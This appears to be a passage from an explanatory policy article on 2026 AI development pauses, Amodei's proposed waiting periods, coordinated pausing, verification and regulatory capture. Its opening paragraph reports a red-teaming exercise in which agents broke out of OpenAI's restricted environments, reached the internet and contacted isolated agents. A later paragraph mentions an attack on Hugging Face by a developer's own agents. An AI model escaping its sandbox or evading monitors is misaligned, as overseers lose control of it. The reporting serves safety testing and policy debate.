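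OpenAI used the short pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded. They found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. These results support Amodei's claim that developers can now make good use of extra time. They also suggest that OpenAI had been training its strongest models in an environment those models could have escaped.

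Most of these pauses followed an incident or a bad test result. Anthropic says nothing had gone wrong when it delayed pretraining, so its delay is the closest of them to proactive governance. However, outsiders cannot tell when the model would otherwise have been ready.

### What would a waiting period do?

Suppose a developer takes 180 days to produce each generation of models. If all work on the next generation stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8% (14 ÷ 180), and a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, by about 42%.

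The actual delay would be much smaller, because only the new model has to wait. Staff can keep working with the help of the old one. If the new model makes research 10% faster than the old model does, staff get as much done in 75 days without it as they would in 68 days with it. The developer loses about 7 days, or 4% of the cycle. With a 14-day wait, it loses little more than one day. Developers can also use the wait to run safety tests they would have run anyway.

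The loss is larger when the new model is more useful. If the new model doubled the pace of research, a 75-day wait would set research back by 37.5 days, or 21% of the cycle, and a 14-day wait would set it back by 7 days, or 4%. A waiting period barely affects ordinary research but slows research more as AI contributes more to it, which is a good property for a rule against runaway self-improvement.

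A wait also limits how many rounds of self-improvement can happen in a year. Even if an AI system could build its successor almost instantly, a 75-day wait would allow only about five rounds a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. But if each of the five rounds doubled the time horizon, the horizon would grow 32-fold in a year, four times as much as at the recent rate. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI is therefore right that the proposal would not prevent a dramatic acceleration. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling the waiting periods "too fast".

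The rule would depend heavily on what counts as a "significantly more capable" model. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30 day look at frontier AI* (2026) cites one tracker's estimate that the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026. A developer that improves its models in small steps could argue that no single step is significant, though an agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. If the rule covered small steps too, a 75-day wait would often be longer than the gap between releases, and a newer model would appear before the older one was allowed to help.

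### Would rivals follow?

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, called the careful developer's dilemma the AI deployment problem in his 2022 essay *Racing Through a Minefield*. A developer that moves quickly may deploy a dangerous system itself, but if it moves slowly, someone less careful may do so first. Karnofsky argues that a lead is valuable only for what the developer does with it. It can work on alignment, protect its models from theft, help others defend themselves, and gather evidence of danger that might persuade its rivals to slow down. On this view, Anthropic's six weeks should be judged by what the company finds and shares in that time. The 18,000 repairs are a start, though they mostly protect Anthropic.

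In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses the relevant work and other developers pause theirs too. Nobody would then fall behind competitors by reporting a bad result. None of the pauses in 2026 worked this way. In its statement, OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

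The White House argues that competition with China makes a legally required slowdown unwise. Its voluntary checks apply to models that show enough hacking ability on a classified benchmark. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. The best argument against a required slowdown is that it is hard to reverse. If American developers gave up their lead and China did not slow down, the most capable systems would be built under a government that American voters and courts cannot influence. A voluntary system gives officials an early look at new models, and they can change the system within weeks if it proves too lax or too strict.

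How much the US could slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead. Hot Air reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 4 November, was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei estimates that American developers are 6 to 12 months ahead. If a 75-day wait actually set them back 7 days per generation, a six-month lead would last for years. If it set them back 37.5 days, the lead would be gone in about five generations, assuming that Chinese developers gained nothing from American progress and did not slow down themselves.

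Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by preventing the theft and copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, casts some doubt on this. It models a race between two players. In one of its four situations, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake. Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but not when its chip supply is cut. If that is right, sharing evidence of danger with Beijing could do more than export controls to end such a situation.

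China's behaviour supports both sides. Its own AI safety framework warns of a trend towards recursive self-improvement, which suggests its officials take the danger seriously. But 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a plan for reaching genuine self-improvement two days before Amodei's first essay. The state-run Global Times called that essay a "Cold War playbook".

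### How near is the danger?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think AI will change society over decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by AI Snake Oil, compares it to electricity and the internet. Researchers invent methods quickly, but companies take longer to turn them into products, and people take longer still to change how they work. This leaves time for ordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They recommend reducing uncertainty and making society resilient enough to absorb and recover from whatever goes wrong. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by increasing inequality.

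Slow adoption does not restrain a developer's own agents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But the attack did little damage, and the companies involved found and fixed the weaknesses. People have learned to manage other technologies in the same way, and this approach will keep working as long as the accidents are survivable.

In May 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, called for governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development, and then to halt frontier development internationally. MIRI argues that if people lose control of a system more capable than themselves, they may have no chance to correct the mistake. On this view, a delay of fixed length makes little sense because nobody knows whether alignment will take two years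 or twenty, and development should resume only when there is evidence that it is safe.

No test can yet provide that evidence, so a halt could last indefinitely. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, every year of delay would leave some people to die of diseases that AI might have cured. A halt would also need the consent of every country able to train a frontier model, or some means of stopping those that refused.

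The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that the US start with domestic measures. Its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the government. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of internal models, which the group claims the US could begin almost at once. Two of its researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also object to Amodei's plan to approve or block models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval might only make reckless development look safe.

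Mowshowitz agrees with much of Amodei's outline but finds Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". In his view, tests and audits achieve little unless someone has to act on the results. He also thinks a company could satisfy the requirement for risk reports without revealing much, since Anthropic already writes one framework to comply with California law and another for its own use. Amodei says he believes that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how he would find out that he was wrong. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant developer, which would show whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to pausing alone.

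### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A slowdown in AI development would be hard to verify, a problem that has limited arms control agreements before. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. The New Indian Express raises the same problem with Amodei's comparison to SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

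A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of progress if inspectors are inside the company. An embedded evaluator could check access records to see when a new model first worked on the code or data for its successor. But the records would not show whether an engineer had asked the new model for advice and then typed in the changes by hand. The exemption for safety research would also cause arguments. For instance, training an agent to recognise an impossible task makes it safer but also a better research assistant.

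Measuring perplexity also requires inspectors, since someone has to run the test on each company's best internal model. Hot Air confidently predicts that no Chinese company will admit Western auditors. A government might accept inspectors from a neutral country, or let inspectors check only chip use, but neither arrangement exists yet. Until one does, other countries will be able to verify a slowdown only in countries that allow inspection.

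### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Amodei's critics suspect him of wanting to slow his competitors. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Hot Air published a complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's strongest models use. Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. A threshold that low would make it harder to guarantee that focus, unless the law also exempted small developers based on their revenue or spending.

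Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence. OpenAI would also benefit from common limits. It says its September pause significantly weakened its competitive position, and shared standards would place similar constraints on its rivals.

A company can gain from a good rule, so these motives do not settle whether the proposals are right, but they are a reason to look at what the companies support in Congress. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Amodei's second essay "very good", but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed did none of the sensible things the essay describes. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws. Amodei has promised that passing as much of the five principles as possible will be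 one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes that someone write the bill the essay describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.
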